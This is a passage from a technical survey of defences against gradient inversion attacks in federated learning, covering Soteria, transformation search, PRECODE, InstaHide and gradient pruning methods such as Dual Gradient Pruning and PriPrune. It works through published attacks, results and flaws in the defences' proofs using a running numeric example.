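A fully connected layer receives a representation r, the list of features that the earlier layers f compute from the image X. As in the division attack, each row of the layer's weight gradient for a single record is a multiple of r. A batch mixes the multiples from different records, but records from different classes mostly affect different rows, and a federated client often holds only a few classes. Sun and colleagues gave each of 100 clients 40 CIFAR-10 images from two classes and inferred the average representation of each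 class from the updates. After one local pass in batches of 32, the inferred and true representations had a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three fully connected layers. After ten passes, the correlation was between 0.70 and 0.82. When clients held a mix of all classes, it was below 0.5.

They also ran DLG, the attack of Zhu and colleagues, on parts of a gradient. DLG could not recover the image from the gradients of the convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, but it worked about as well with the inferred representations as with the whole gradient. Sun and colleagues concluded that a client only has to protect the representation.

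The client therefore looks for an altered representation r′ that differs from r in at most q entries and leads to the worst possible reconstruction X′:

$$\max_{r'} \lVert X - X' \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r - r' \rVert_0 \le q$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that differ. Sun and colleagues assume that f has an inverse and treat it as linear for small changes. Under these assumptions, the solution is for the client to score each entry by its size divided by how strongly it responds to changes in the image, then set the q entries with the highest scores to zero. An entry that barely responds to the image scores high because even a small error in it causes a large error in the reconstruction.

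Suppose that (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) from the running example is now the representation, and that its entries respond to the image with strengths 0.5, 3 and 0.25. Dividing each entry by its strength gives scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 2, so with q = 1 the client zeroes the third entry. The layer's gradient changes from (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40) to (−0.08, −0.36, 0, −0.40). Pruning by size would have removed the −0.08 instead. The client uses r′ only to compute this one gradient. The prediction and the gradients of all other layers come from the true r, which is why the defence reduces accuracy so little. The remaining entries are exact, so dividing the first two by −0.40 still returns 0.2 and 0.9.

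In the main experiments, 100 clients each held 200 images from two classes, and the attacker tried to reconstruct single images. On a CIFAR-10 example, withholding 50–60% of the layer's gradient made the reconstruction unrecognisable, but withholding the smallest 80% of the whole update did not. When reconstructions were unrecognisable, Soteria did not reduce accuracy, while pruning and noise reduced it by up to 6% against DLG and up to 9% against the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues. At equal accuracy, the attacker's mean squared error was up to 160 times as large with Soteria as with the other defences. But Sun and colleagues stopped the cosine attack after 120 iterations, and a later team ran it for 4,000. They also warned that an image people can't recognise may still contain private information.

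### What "provable" covered

The title refers to a lower bound on the attacker's error:

$$\lVert X - X' \rVert_p \ge \frac{\lVert r - r' \rVert_p}{\lVert \nabla_X f \rVert_p}$$

In the example, r and r′ are 0.5 apart. If the norm of the derivative of f is 5, the Euclidean distance between the reconstruction and the true image must be at least 0.1. For a 32 × 32 colour image, that still allows a nearly perfect copy, with a PSNR of 55 dB.

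The bound also assumes that f has an inverse at r and r′, but image classifiers discard information, so many images can share a representation. Because X′ is defined as the image the attacker gets by inverting r′, the theorem does not cover an attacker who fills in the missing entries or works from other layers. A second theorem shows that FedAvg still converges with Soteria, but only for strongly convex losses, which excludes ordinary neural networks. Sun and colleagues checked it on logistic regression. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) notes that Soteria gives no provable privacy protection.

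### The Bayes-optimal attacker

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, worked out what the best possible attacker would do. This attacker knows how common each image is, p(x), and how likely a client with image x is to send the update g, which is p(g|x). A guess succeeds if it lies within a distance $\delta$ of the true image. By Bayes' rule, the best guess is

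$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x_0} \int_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \delta} p(g \mid x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

A practical attack starts from random noise and adjusts it to maximise $\log p(g|x) + \log p(x)$, where $p(g|x)$ encodes what the attacker knows about the defence. If the client adds Gaussian noise and all images are equally likely, this is equivalent to minimising DLG's squared distance between gradients. The attack of Geiping and colleagues corresponds to a different $p(g|x)$, with total variation as the prior. Each of these older attacks is close to optimal against some defence, which may not be the one the client uses.

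To measure the difference, Balunović and colleagues set a random half of each gradient's entries to zero and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On CIFAR-10 images and an untrained network, the attack with the correct p(g|x) reached 20.7 dB, compared with 18.7 dB for cosine similarity and 16.6 dB for squared distance. The correct attack accounts for the chance that an entry near zero was pruned, whereas squared distance treats it as unpruned. With Gaussian noise alone, the correct attack and squared distance both reached about 21.8 dB, as the theory predicts.

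Soteria changes the gradient of one layer and leaves the others exact, so an optimal attacker relies almost entirely on the others. Balunović and colleagues ignored the defended layer's gradient and matched the rest. They tested a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, and defended the largest layer, which held about 80% of the weights, with a pruning rate of 80%. Early in training, the reconstructions of single CIFAR-10 images were very close to the originals, but they got worse over the ten epochs tested. The attack also worked when Soteria defended the second-largest layer. A higher pruning rate would not help, since the attacker discards the whole layer. An attacker who does not know which layer the client defends can try each in turn.

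Balunović and colleagues still had the gradients of two fully connected layers, and their attack was stronger than DLG. This may explain why their result seems to contradict the finding that convolutional gradients alone reveal too little. Soteria may work better in a network whose only fully connected layer is the defended one.

The results of recent comparisons depend on how much the attacker knows. *CENSOR* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, compared several defences against existing attacks on the first training round, using ten images per dataset. Soteria outperformed CENSOR by 2–18%, depending on the metric, but did less well against attacks that search the output of an image generator. *SVDefense* (2025) tested Soteria, PRECODE, CENSOR and two pruning defences on MNIST against attackers who adapted to each defence, and found that the protection dropped significantly. Jiang, Ma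 and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, add that changing gradients is not enough if clients also upload batch normalisation statistics.

### Automatic transformation search

Gao, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy-preserving Collaborative Learning with Automatic Transformation Search*, changed the training images instead of modifying the gradient directly. Image classifiers often train on shifted, rotated or recoloured copies as well as the originals. Gao and colleagues had clients train only on the altered copies, and searched for alterations that make gradient matching fail.

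Their library held 50 transformations. Sequences of up to three give 127,550 possible policies, of which they sampled 1,500. Training and attacking a model for each would have taken too long, so they computed two quicker scores. The privacy score is the average similarity between the gradient the attacker would see and the gradients at points on a straight line from random noise to the transformed image. Similarities of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 at four evenly spaced points give a score of 0.45, and the attacker can follow the rising similarity towards the image. Similarities of 0, 0, 0 and 0.2 give a score of 0.05, and the attacker gets no guidance until the guess is nearly right. Across 100 policies, the score had a correlation of 0.70 with the PSNR of actual attacks.

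The accuracy score uses an untrained network's responses to a batch of transformed images to estimate whether a model could still learn from them. The search took 2.5 hours on one graphics processor. Clients then transform each image with a policy picked at random from the best ones. Horizontal shifts, which leave a black strip, and changes to brightness or contrast hid images best.

On CIFAR-100 with a 20-layer ResNet, Gao and colleagues attacked single images and compared the searched policies with other defences:

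| Defence | PSNR of reconstruction (dB) | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 76.9% |
| Random transformations | 11.4 | 73.9% |
| Searched transformations | 7.6 | 77.9% |
| Pruning rate 70% | 12.0 | 77.1% |
| Pruning rate 99% | 10.9 | 58.3% |
| Gaussian noise, scale 0.01 | 11.4 | 48.2% |
| Laplace noise, scale 0.01 | 9.7 | 39.6% |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the policies reduced accuracy by about three percentage points. The attack was weak even without the defence, reconstructing images at only 13.9 dB. Gao and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

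Balunović and colleagues ran the existing attack by Geiping and colleagues during the first steps of training, on the same kind of convolutional network and with the same policies. They recovered high-quality images during the first 10 to 20 steps, but the attack was no longer reliable by step 50. Gao and colleagues had computed their privacy score on a partly trained model, so their search never selected policies for an untrained network, where federated training often starts.

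This leaves clients exposed only briefly, but it affects every client in the first rounds. Starting from a pre-trained model may not prevent the exposure, since Jiang and colleagues report that gradients from such a model are more sensitive to private data early in training. A malicious server could also recreate the exposure in any round by sending out untrained parameters.

### PRECODE

*PRECODE* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2021) changes the model itself, so all clients have to adopt the defence together. It inserts a variational bottleneck just before the output layer. The bottleneck's first layer turns the incoming features into 256 means and 256 standard deviations, which define 256 normal distributions. The client draws one random number from each distribution, and a second layer expands the draws into new features for the output layer to classify. An extra loss term keeps the distributions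 close to a standard normal.

The random draws disrupt gradient matching because the model draws new numbers each time the attacker runs a guess through it, so the same guess gives a different gradient at every step. Scheliga and colleagues attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images and counted a reconstruction as successful if its structural similarity to the original (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) was at least 0.6. On a fully connected network, PRECODE reduced the success rate from 100% to zero and accuracy from 54.9% to 54.2%. On LeNet, a small convolutional network, success fell from 42% to zero and accuracy from 61.2% to 59.0%. Noise strong enough to stop the attack lowered accuracy by 12 points on the first network and 7 on the second.

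Scheliga and colleagues cautioned that they had tested only attacks that search for an image, and that analytical attacks might still work. Balunović and colleagues tried the oldest analytical attack, division, on a network of five fully connected layers with the bottleneck before the last one. Every reconstruction was perfect, with a PSNR above 150 dB. Division still works because the random draw changes the error signal that reaches the first layer but not the input. If the draw changed the error signal in the running example from −0.4 to −0.3, the gradient would be (−0.06, −0.27, −0.15, −0.30), and dividing by the last entry would still give (0.2, 0.9, 0.5).

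The designers replied in *Combining Variational Modeling with Partial Gradient Perturbation to Prevent Deep Gradient Leakage* (Scheliga, Mäder and Seeland, 2022). They recommend removing the biases from all fully connected layers, which they say stops analytical attacks without harming the model. This seems too optimistic for a single record, because the gradient of a layer without a bias still reveals everything about the input except its scale. Dividing (−0.06, −0.27, −0.15) by −0.27 gives (0.22, 1, 0.56), which is the same picture at a different brightness.

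Scheliga and colleagues also published an attack on their own defence, PRECODE. The gradients of the last two layers were almost ten times as large as the others and changed randomly at every step, so they dominated the attacker's measure of distance between gradients. An attacker who ignores the bottleneck and everything after it, and matches only the earlier layers, can disable the protection completely. Scheliga and colleagues therefore combined PRECODE with perturbation of selected layers' gradients. They report that this prevented leakage on four architectures with less perturbation than the usual methods need. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning with Convolutional Variational Bottlenecks* (2023) instead moves the random step earlier in the network, which leaves an attacker fewer undisturbed layers to match.

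The adaptive attack in *SVDefense* keeps the random layers and searches for the client's random draws together with the image. On MNIST, this raised the PSNR of reconstructions from 3.6 dB to 57.4 dB. Moving the bottleneck forward may not help against such an attacker, who can use the gradients on both sides of it.

### MixUp and InstaHide

MixUp replaces each training image with a weighted blend of k images and blends their labels with the same weights. *InstaHide* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2020) showed that this does not reliably hide the originals. If a client uses an image in several blends, an attacker can find those blends, because two that share an image resemble each other more than two that do not. Averaging them brings out the shared image. If the client blends each private image only once, with public images, the attacker can check each public image against the blend and subtract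 those that match. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) finds that mixing k images has much the same effect as making the batch k times as large.

In each epoch of InstaHide, the client blends every private image with one other private image and k − 2 images from a large public collection. As a second step, it randomly flips the signs of the pixel values, which average zero before the flips. For example, blending two images with pixel values (0.6, −0.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.5, 0.4), using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gives (0.28, −0.04, 0.28). If the first and third signs flip, the client trains on (−0.28, −0.04, −0.28). It never reuses the flips or the choice of images.

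With k = 4, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.9% to 73.2% on CIFAR-100. Private training with noise reached 72% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, a version that mixes only private images scored 72.6%, against 77.4% for ordinary training. The 72.6% score required encoding the test images too, and accuracy was 1.4% without that step.

Huang and colleagues argued that an attacker who sees only updates cannot learn more than one who has the encoded images. To decode those images, they argued, the attacker would have to search through about $10^{14}$ combinations of public images when k = 4 and there are ten million public images. They invited attacks by publishing 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, made with k = 6.

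Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images in under an hour. They avoided the search through public images altogether:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which makes the random flips irrelevant. In the example above this leaves (0.28, 0.04, 0.28).
2. They trained a neural network to judge whether two encodings share a private image. It was right 91% of the time.
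3. They compared all pairs of encodings and grouped them into 100 clusters, one per private image. A second network, which compared an encoding with four members of a cluster, was 96% accurate and helped assign each encoding to two clusters.
4. They read the blending weights off the labels.
5. They searched for the 100 images that best explained all the absolute values, treating the public images as random noise.

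Raising k makes the last step of the attack easier, because a sum of many public images looks more like random noise. Carlini and colleagues conclude that InstaHide would be broken even with k above 100. Raising k also lowers accuracy.

Huang and colleagues had expected such clustering to be practical only for very small datasets, and 100 images is small. A client training on 5,000 images for 50 epochs would produce 250,000 encodings, with 2,500 times as many pairs to compare as for 100 images. The attack would be slower, but the work grows only with the square of the number of encodings. Carlini and colleagues also attacked images that had a single encoding each, assuming the attacker knows the public collection. For k = 4 and 9,900 public images, they restored the signs with a generative network and then repeatedly subtracted the public image most similar to the blend. They identified all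 three public images in 69% of cases.

They also proved a limit on every encoding of this kind. If models trained on the encoded data are useful, there are two datasets of m records, differing in one record, that some attacker can tell apart from their encodings with an advantage over guessing on the order of 1/m. This rules out secrecy as strong as encryption's but not differential privacy, which allows a small advantage.

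In a footnote to a later version of their paper, Huang and colleagues conceded that the attack suggests their security analysis may need revision, and promised an update.

Carlini and colleagues attacked InstaHide starting from its encodings, which a federated server does not receive. The server would first have to rebuild them from updates, and the gradient-matching attack that Huang and colleagues tried against InstaHide failed. This may be partly because random sign flips weaken the total variation prior, but an attacker can apply the prior to absolute values instead, as *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* does. InstaHide adds little protection once the server has the encodings, so a client that uses it depends mainly on how hard its updates are to invert.

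## Pruning: which part of the update is withheld

A client can also train on its real images, with an unchanged model, and withhold part of the update, which is called pruning. The pruning rate is the share of entries withheld. Engineers developed pruning to save bandwidth and computation, and they disagree about its value for privacy. SoteriaFL clients also withhold most entries, but their privacy comes from the noise they add first. With pruning alone, the entries the client sends are exact, so the protection depends on how many it withholds and which ones.

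### Four rules on one gradient

The record in the running example has the input (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and the gradient (−0.08, −0.36, −0.20, −0.40), where the last entry is the bias gradient. Suppose the client withholds two of the four entries. The server knows which two, because the client has to tell it where the remaining values belong. An attacker who also knows the rule can work out the following:

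| Entries withheld | Entries sent | What the attacker learns about the input |
|---|---|---|
| The two smallest (top-k) | −0.36, −0.40 | The second pixel is exactly 0.9, and the others are no brighter |
| The two largest | −0.08, −0.20 | The first pixel is 0.4 times as bright as the third, and the second is at least as bright as the third |
| The largest and the smallest | −0.36, −0.20 | The third pixel is 0.56 times as bright as the second, and the first is no brighter than the third |
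| Two at random, here the second and third | −0.08, −0.40 | The first pixel is exactly 0.2 |

Top-k selection keeps the k largest entries. Here it always reveals the brightest pixel, because each weight gradient is proportional to its pixel. Withholding only the largest entry, the bias gradient, gives little protection. The attacker still recovers the image except for its overall brightness, as with a layer that has no bias, and the PSNR here is 23 dB.

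Random selection hides more of the input in this tiny layer than it would in a wide one. Suppose a fully connected first layer has 100 active outputs, and the client trains on one record and sends a random eighth of the gradient entries. Each row sent is a multiple of the same input with different entries missing. The probability that a given pixel is missing from all 100 rows is about one in 600,000, and the attacker can combine rows that share entries to fill the gaps. Top-k selection would tend to leave out the same dark pixels in every row.

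A high pruning rate does not guarantee protection either. The image classifier ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a client that withholds 99% of its update still sends about 110,000 numbers. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels consists of only 3,072 numbers. In principle, the attacker has more than enough numbers to reconstruct the image, so pruning helps only if it makes the search for the image fail.

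### Sharing one eighth of the update

In *Noiseless Privacy-Preserving Decentralized Learning*, Biswas, Even and colleagues (2024) compared top-k and random selection while designing Shatter, a system for training without a server. A hundred participants each trained LeNet on 16 ImageNet photographs and sent the result to others, who tried to rebuild the photographs using ROG, the attack from *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning*. ROG searches for a low-dimensional version of the image and then improves it with a pretrained neural network. The attackers knew the correct labels and attacked in the first round, when gradient inversion works best.

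The reconstructions still showed what was in the photographs when participants shared the largest eighth of the entries in their updates. When participants shared a random eighth instead, the reconstructions were blurry and the average LPIPS over all 1,600 images was nearly three times as high. Biswas and colleagues explain that top-k selection shares the entries that influence training most, which are also the ones a gradient-matching attack relies on.

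In the running example, the two largest entries hold 86% of the gradient's squared length, so the pruned gradient points in nearly the same direction as the full one, with a cosine similarity of 0.93. Two random entries hold 50% on average. In a large network, a random eighth of the entries holds about an eighth of the squared length, giving a cosine similarity of about 0.35, while the largest eighth usually holds far more.

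By the same arithmetic, a client that sends a random eighth of its update loses 87.5% of the update's squared length on average, which hinders training. Top-k selection never loses more than that. If the client multiplies the entries it sends by eight to keep the average correct, as in SoteriaFL's random sparsification, omega is 7. Biswas and colleagues cite earlier findings that partial sharing slows convergence and lowers final accuracy, but did not measure these effects in this test. Shatter avoids them by sending the rest of the update to other receivers.

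### When random selection protects less

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite ranking in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*. They argued that a defence may look good only because the attack used to test it is weak, so they ran four attacks on each defence and counted only the most successful one. They compared defences by the model's final training loss.

The first of the four attacks is the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues, with known normalisation statistics. The second treats the inputs in a batch as mixed signals and separates them. In the third, known as Robbing the Fed, a malicious server adds a layer that captures images. Liu and colleagues designed the fourth themselves. It first recovers the features that enter the last layer, then searches for images that match both these features and the gradient.

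They attacked 50 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 trained for one epoch. The results below are for some of the settings, with batches of four images. The error is the root mean squared error of the best attack, so a higher value means more privacy.

| Defence | Error of the best attack | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to length 4 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Random 90% withheld | 0.19 | 0.46 |
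| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.22 | over 1.5 |
| Smallest 50% withheld | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Smallest 90% withheld | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Smallest 99% withheld | 0.27 | 0.94 |

An attacker who filled every image with the dataset's average colour would have an error of about 0.25. Withholding the smallest 90% of entries therefore left the best attack no better than this guess, while withholding the smallest 50% gave no more protection than clipping. Liu and colleagues conclude that pruning is the strongest of the defences they considered, but they did not test rules that withhold the largest entries.

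These experiments also show no clear sign that random selection trains worse than top-k. With 90% of the update withheld, random selection had a higher final loss than top-k at batch sizes of two and eight, but a lower one at four. The losses vary erratically between neighbouring settings, so small differences mean little.

The theory of Liu and colleagues suggests why the two studies disagree about random selection. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, they analysed an attack that averages over the hidden units to recover a batch of B inputs. If the client drops a random share p of the units, the attack still works as if the layer were narrower, and its error is at most on the order of

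$$B\sqrt{\frac{\text{input size}}{(1-p)\times\text{hidden units}}}$$

Dropping 90% of the entries at random raises this limit by a factor of about 3.2, which a wide layer can tolerate. Top-k selection depends on the data, so the remaining entries are no longer a fair sample and the averaging argument fails. Liu and colleagues' attack uses this averaging in its first step. ROG does not, and it benefits most from the largest entries, which top-k keeps. Whether random or top-k pruning protects better therefore depends on the attack.

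Liu and colleagues did not prove that top-k selection stops every attack. They found no upper limit on the error of their own attack against it, but another attack might still succeed. They did prove a lower limit on any attacker's error, which depends on how much of the gradient's sensitivity to the images the withheld entries carry. If the smallest 90% of entries carry 20% of the squared sensitivity, withholding them raises the limit by only 12%. The limit is also proportional to the noise in the gradient the attacker observes, so it is zero if the client adds no noise.

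### Withholding both ends: Dual Gradient Pruning

In *Revisiting Gradient Pruning*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued that top-k selection is weak because the pruned gradient stays close to the real one and the largest entries reveal the label. In the output layer, the error signal for the correct class is as large in magnitude as all the others combined (−0.4 against +0.4 in the running example), so the largest entries are concentrated in that class's row.

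In Dual Gradient Pruning, the client sorts the entries in each layer by size, drops the largest $k_1$ percent and the smallest $k_2$ percent, and sends the rest. Dropping the largest entries is meant to stop gradient matching. Dropping many small ones breaks the patterns that a malicious server plants in the model, saves bandwidth and reduces accuracy only slightly. In most experiments $k_1$ was 5 and $k_2$ was 75, so clients sent 20% of the entries.

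Discarding the largest entries for good would harm training, so clients use error feedback, adding what they withheld to their next gradient before they prune again. In the running example, a client that drops the smallest and largest entries sends −0.36 and −0.20 and stores −0.08 and −0.40. If the gradient stayed the same, the client would send the same two values in the second round. By the third round, the first entry would have grown to −0.24, leaving −0.20 as the smallest, so the client would send −0.24 and withhold −0.20. A server that logs the messages can divide −0.24 by three to recover −0.08. The bias gradient would grow to −1.20 and still be withheld as the largest entry.

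Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and compared the method with earlier defences. The table gives the LPIPS of reconstructions for two of their four attacks, and a higher LPIPS means more privacy. In the malicious-server attack, Robbing the Fed, the server adds a layer and recovers images from the differences between the gradients of neighbouring rows.

| Defence | LPIPS, cosine attack | LPIPS, malicious server | Accuracy |
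|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.023 | 93.6% |
| Soteria | 0.190 | 0.023 | 92.9% |
| PRECODE | 0.371 | 0.025 | 92.8% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.023 | 76.0% |
| Top-k, 80% withheld | 0.029 | 0.523 | 93.4% |
| Dual Gradient Pruning, 80% withheld | 0.316 | 0.527 | 93.4% |

Soteria and PRECODE leave the gradient exact in the layer that the malicious server adds, so the server recovers the images as if there were no defence. Clients that prune every layer also prune the added one. Noise probably failed because the attacker sums many entries of the added layer and the noise averages out. Top-k selection stopped the malicious server but not the cosine attack. Xue and colleagues report that top-k needed a pruning rate above 95%, with lower accuracy, to match the privacy of their method.

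The two settings protect against different attacks. Raising the total pruning rate from 48% to 80% increased the malicious server's LPIPS from 0.426 to 0.527, and raising it further to 96% added almost nothing. With the total at 80%, raising the share of large entries from 5% to 20% increased the cosine attack's LPIPS from 0.316 to 0.383 and lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 92.8%. Without error feedback, accuracy was poor and some models did not converge, though complex models suffered less.

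The privacy theorem supports the defence less strongly than the experiments do. It shows that if an attack can match the real gradient to within some error, the same attack on a pruned gradient has an error at most a fixed amount larger. This is an upper bound on the attacker's error, but a privacy guarantee needs a lower bound. Xue and colleagues also derive a minimum distance between the real image and the reconstruction, similar to Soteria's bound, but call this result non-rigorous. It assumes that the attacker finds an image whose gradient equals the pruned gradient, including the zeros, which need not be true if the attacker compares only the entries the client sent.

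The convergence proof assumes that the client sends at least a fixed share of the squared length of the vector it prunes. A gradient concentrated in the largest 5% of its entries breaks this assumption, and the growing bias entry in the example would eventually break it too.

Dual Gradient Pruning shrinks the upload, but the download stays nearly full size because clients withhold different entries and the averaged update has few gaps. In a variant, one randomly chosen client broadcasts the positions of its largest entries, and every client selects from those positions. Xue and colleagues leave analysis of the variant's privacy for future work and concede that it fails if that client is malicious.

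### PriPrune: a mask for each client

*PriPrune* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) starts with clients that already prune their models to save computation, for instance with PruneFL, and adds a second pruning step for privacy just before they send their updates. The paper assumes an honest-but-curious server that attacks the update from a single round.

The PriPrune paper first compared three rules, each withholding another 30% of the weights beyond those PruneFL already prunes. Withholding the weights with the largest gradients gave the most privacy and the lowest accuracy. Random withholding gave the highest accuracy, and a mixture of the two fell in between. The PriPrune method withholds mainly the weights with the largest gradients and tries to recover the lost accuracy in two ways.

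The first is pseudo-pruning, in which the client withholds a weight from the server but keeps using it. Suppose the four weights in the running example are (0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05) and the learning rate is 0.25. After one step they are (0.32, 0.19, 0.30, 0.15). If the client withholds the second and fourth, it sends (0.32, 0, 0.30, 0). In the next round it takes the first and third weights from the new global model but restores its own 0.19 and 0.15 before training. At equal pruning rates, pseudo-pruning gave clearly higher accuracy than discarding the weights. However, as Chu and colleagues write the algorithm, the server includes the zeros in its average, so a weight that half of the clients withhold shrinks by about half in the global model.

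The second is a mask that each client learns during training. For every weight j, the client holds a probability $\alpha_j$ of withholding it, and adjusts the weights and the probabilities together to minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{acc}} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{pri}} \sum_j c_j \log \alpha_j \;+\; \lambda_{\text{sha}} \sum_j \alpha_j$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises a low probability of withholding a weight with a large gradient. In it, $c_j$ is the size of weight j's gradient as a share of its layer's total, multiplied by the layer's share of the model's weights. The third term penalises withholding in general. Ignoring the training loss, the two penalties balance at $\alpha_j = (\lambda_{\text{pri}}/\lambda_{\text{sha}})\,c_j$, capped at 1, so the probability of withholding a weight is proportional to its gradient's relative size.

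In the running example, treated as a one-layer model, the gradient shares are 0.08, 0.35, 0.19 and 0.38. If $\lambda_{\text{pri}}$ is twice $\lambda_{\text{sha}}$, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.69, 0.38 and 0.77. At the end of the round, the client withholds every weight whose probability is above one half, here the second and fourth.

During training the client draws a random mask from these probabilities, and a yes-or-no draw has no slope to follow downhill. Gumbel-Softmax sampling gets around this. The client adds random noise from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to the logarithms of $\alpha_j$ and $1-\alpha_j$. Choosing whichever sum is larger selects "withhold" with probability exactly $\alpha_j$. The client then replaces this hard choice with a smooth one:

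$$v_j = \frac{e^{(\log \alpha_j + G_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log \alpha_j + G_1)/\tau} + e^{(\log(1-\alpha_j) + G_0)/\tau}}$$

For $\alpha_j = 0.69$ and noise values $G_1 = 0.2$ and $G_0 = 0.5$, the score for "withhold" is higher by 0.5. This gives $v_j = 0.73$ at temperature $\tau = 0.5$ and $v_j = 0.99$ at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature puts $v_j$ close to 0 or 1, but $v_j$ still changes smoothly with $\alpha_j$, so the client can learn this probability by gradient descent.

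### The mutual-information bound

Chu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how many bits one round reveals about a client's data. It covers any pruned model, not only PriPrune. With a pruning rate p and batches of B records, the limit is

$$I \;\le\; 1 + \frac{1-p}{2\ln 2} + 2\Delta - 2\log B + d^*\log(2\pi e)$$

Here $d^*$, which is at most $d$, is the number of directions in which the gradient varies independently, and $\Delta$ depends on how strongly it varies. The limit is $T$ times as large over $T$ rounds. Chu and colleagues conclude that the limit falls as the pruning rate rises.

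The bound falls only slightly as p rises. The term containing p changes by about 0.72 bits as p goes from 0 to 1, and by 0.43 bits from 30% to 90%. The last term contributes 4.1 bits for every direction. The model in the paper's FEMNIST experiments has 6.6 million weights. If the gradient varied independently in only 1% of that many directions, the last term would come to about 270,000 bits. A batch of 20 FEMNIST images, at 28 × 28 pixels and eight bits per pixel, holds about 125,000 bits, so the bound would allow the update to reveal the whole batch.

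Even the 0.72 bits come from a loose step in the proof. The term with p represents the uncertainty about the pruning mask. Chu and colleagues first write it as the entropy of a single yes-or-no choice, which never exceeds 1 bit, and then replace it with a larger expression that falls as p rises. Using 1 instead would have given a tighter bound that does not depend on p. A real mask involves one such choice for every weight, so its entropy can be far larger than 1 bit.

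If pruning lowers the limit substantially, it must do so through $d^*$. Gradients that are zero at the pruned weights vary in fewer directions, which could remove a large share of the bits. But the theorem does not connect $d^*$ to the pruning rate, and the proof bounds the pruned weights by the entropy of the whole gradient plus that of the mask. The proof also drops a joint entropy by assuming it can't be negative, which is true for discrete values but not for the continuous ones the proof later uses.

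### Reading the mask from the zeros

The experiments by Chu and colleagues are better evidence. They first tried the cosine attack of Geiping and colleagues on pruned models, and it failed at pruning rates as low as 20%. The server estimates the gradient by subtracting a client's previous weights from its new ones, so it gets a false value wherever the client sent a zero. If the previous weights in the running example were (0.30, 0.10, 0.25, 0.05) and the client now sends (0.32, 0, 0.30, 0), subtracting and dividing by −0.25 gives (−0.08, 0.40, −0.20, 0.20). The second and fourth entries are wrong, even in sign.

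The Sparse Gradient Inversion attack first recovers the mask. A trained weight is almost never exactly zero, so the server treats every zero as withheld and ignores those positions. This leaves (−0.08, ?, −0.20, ?), and the server runs the cosine attack on the remaining values. The new attack beat the old one at every pruning rate and for every pruning method tested. The server could still rebuild images with 90% of the weights pruned, so ordinary pruning had protected clients mainly against an attacker who had not looked for the zeros.

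As published, the attack on PriPrune is still weaker than it could be, because it applies the mask to the observed gradient but not to the gradient of the guessed image. In the running example, the gradient of the correct image has a cosine similarity of only 0.37 with the two entries the client sent, because the two withheld entries hold most of the length. Wrong images could score better. If the attacker masked both gradients, the correct image would score 1. Pseudo-pruning also makes the attack harder, since the client computes its gradient at a model that contains weights the server has never seen. A single withheld weight changes the gradient little, but a third of a model might change it a lot.

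Chu and colleagues measured privacy by normalised mutual information (NMI), which compares the pixel values of the original and rebuilt images. It is 0 if one says nothing about the other and 1 if they match perfectly. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 193 writers, each of whom was one client, they reported that PriPrune improved the privacy of PruneFL by 36.3% without reducing accuracy. The percentage is the relative drop in NMI. Chu and colleagues' journal version (2024) raises it to 45.5%, with these scores for four pruning methods:

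| Pruning method | FEMNIST, alone | FEMNIST, with PriPrune | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with PriPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PruneFL | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| FedDST | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| SynFlow | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SNIP | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are much smaller, between 8% and 28%. The accuracy claim is relative to the same pruning method without PriPrune, not to FedAvg with the full model. A fixed rule that withheld the 60% of weights with the largest gradients reached a similar NMI on FEMNIST but was less accurate than PruneFL. On FEMNIST, PriPrune reduced the number of weights sent by 32% and lengthened local training by 0.18 seconds. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the number by 16% and lengthened training by 0.50 seconds.

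These results required tuning the three $\lambda$ weights. On FEMNIST, Chu and colleagues tried 27 combinations, which gave NMI scores from 0.118 to 0.171, and they used different weights for each dataset and pruning method. A client tuning the weights this way would have to attack its own updates to find out which combination protects it.

### Pruning and membership inference

Membership inference is easier than reconstruction because the attacker already has the record and only needs to compute its gradient, apply the client's mask and compare the result with the update. If the client in the running example trained on that single record and sent only −0.36 and −0.40, the record's gradient would match both numbers exactly. Pruning makes the comparison less certain for large batches, but the 110,000 remaining numbers are still a lot of evidence about whether the client trained on the record.

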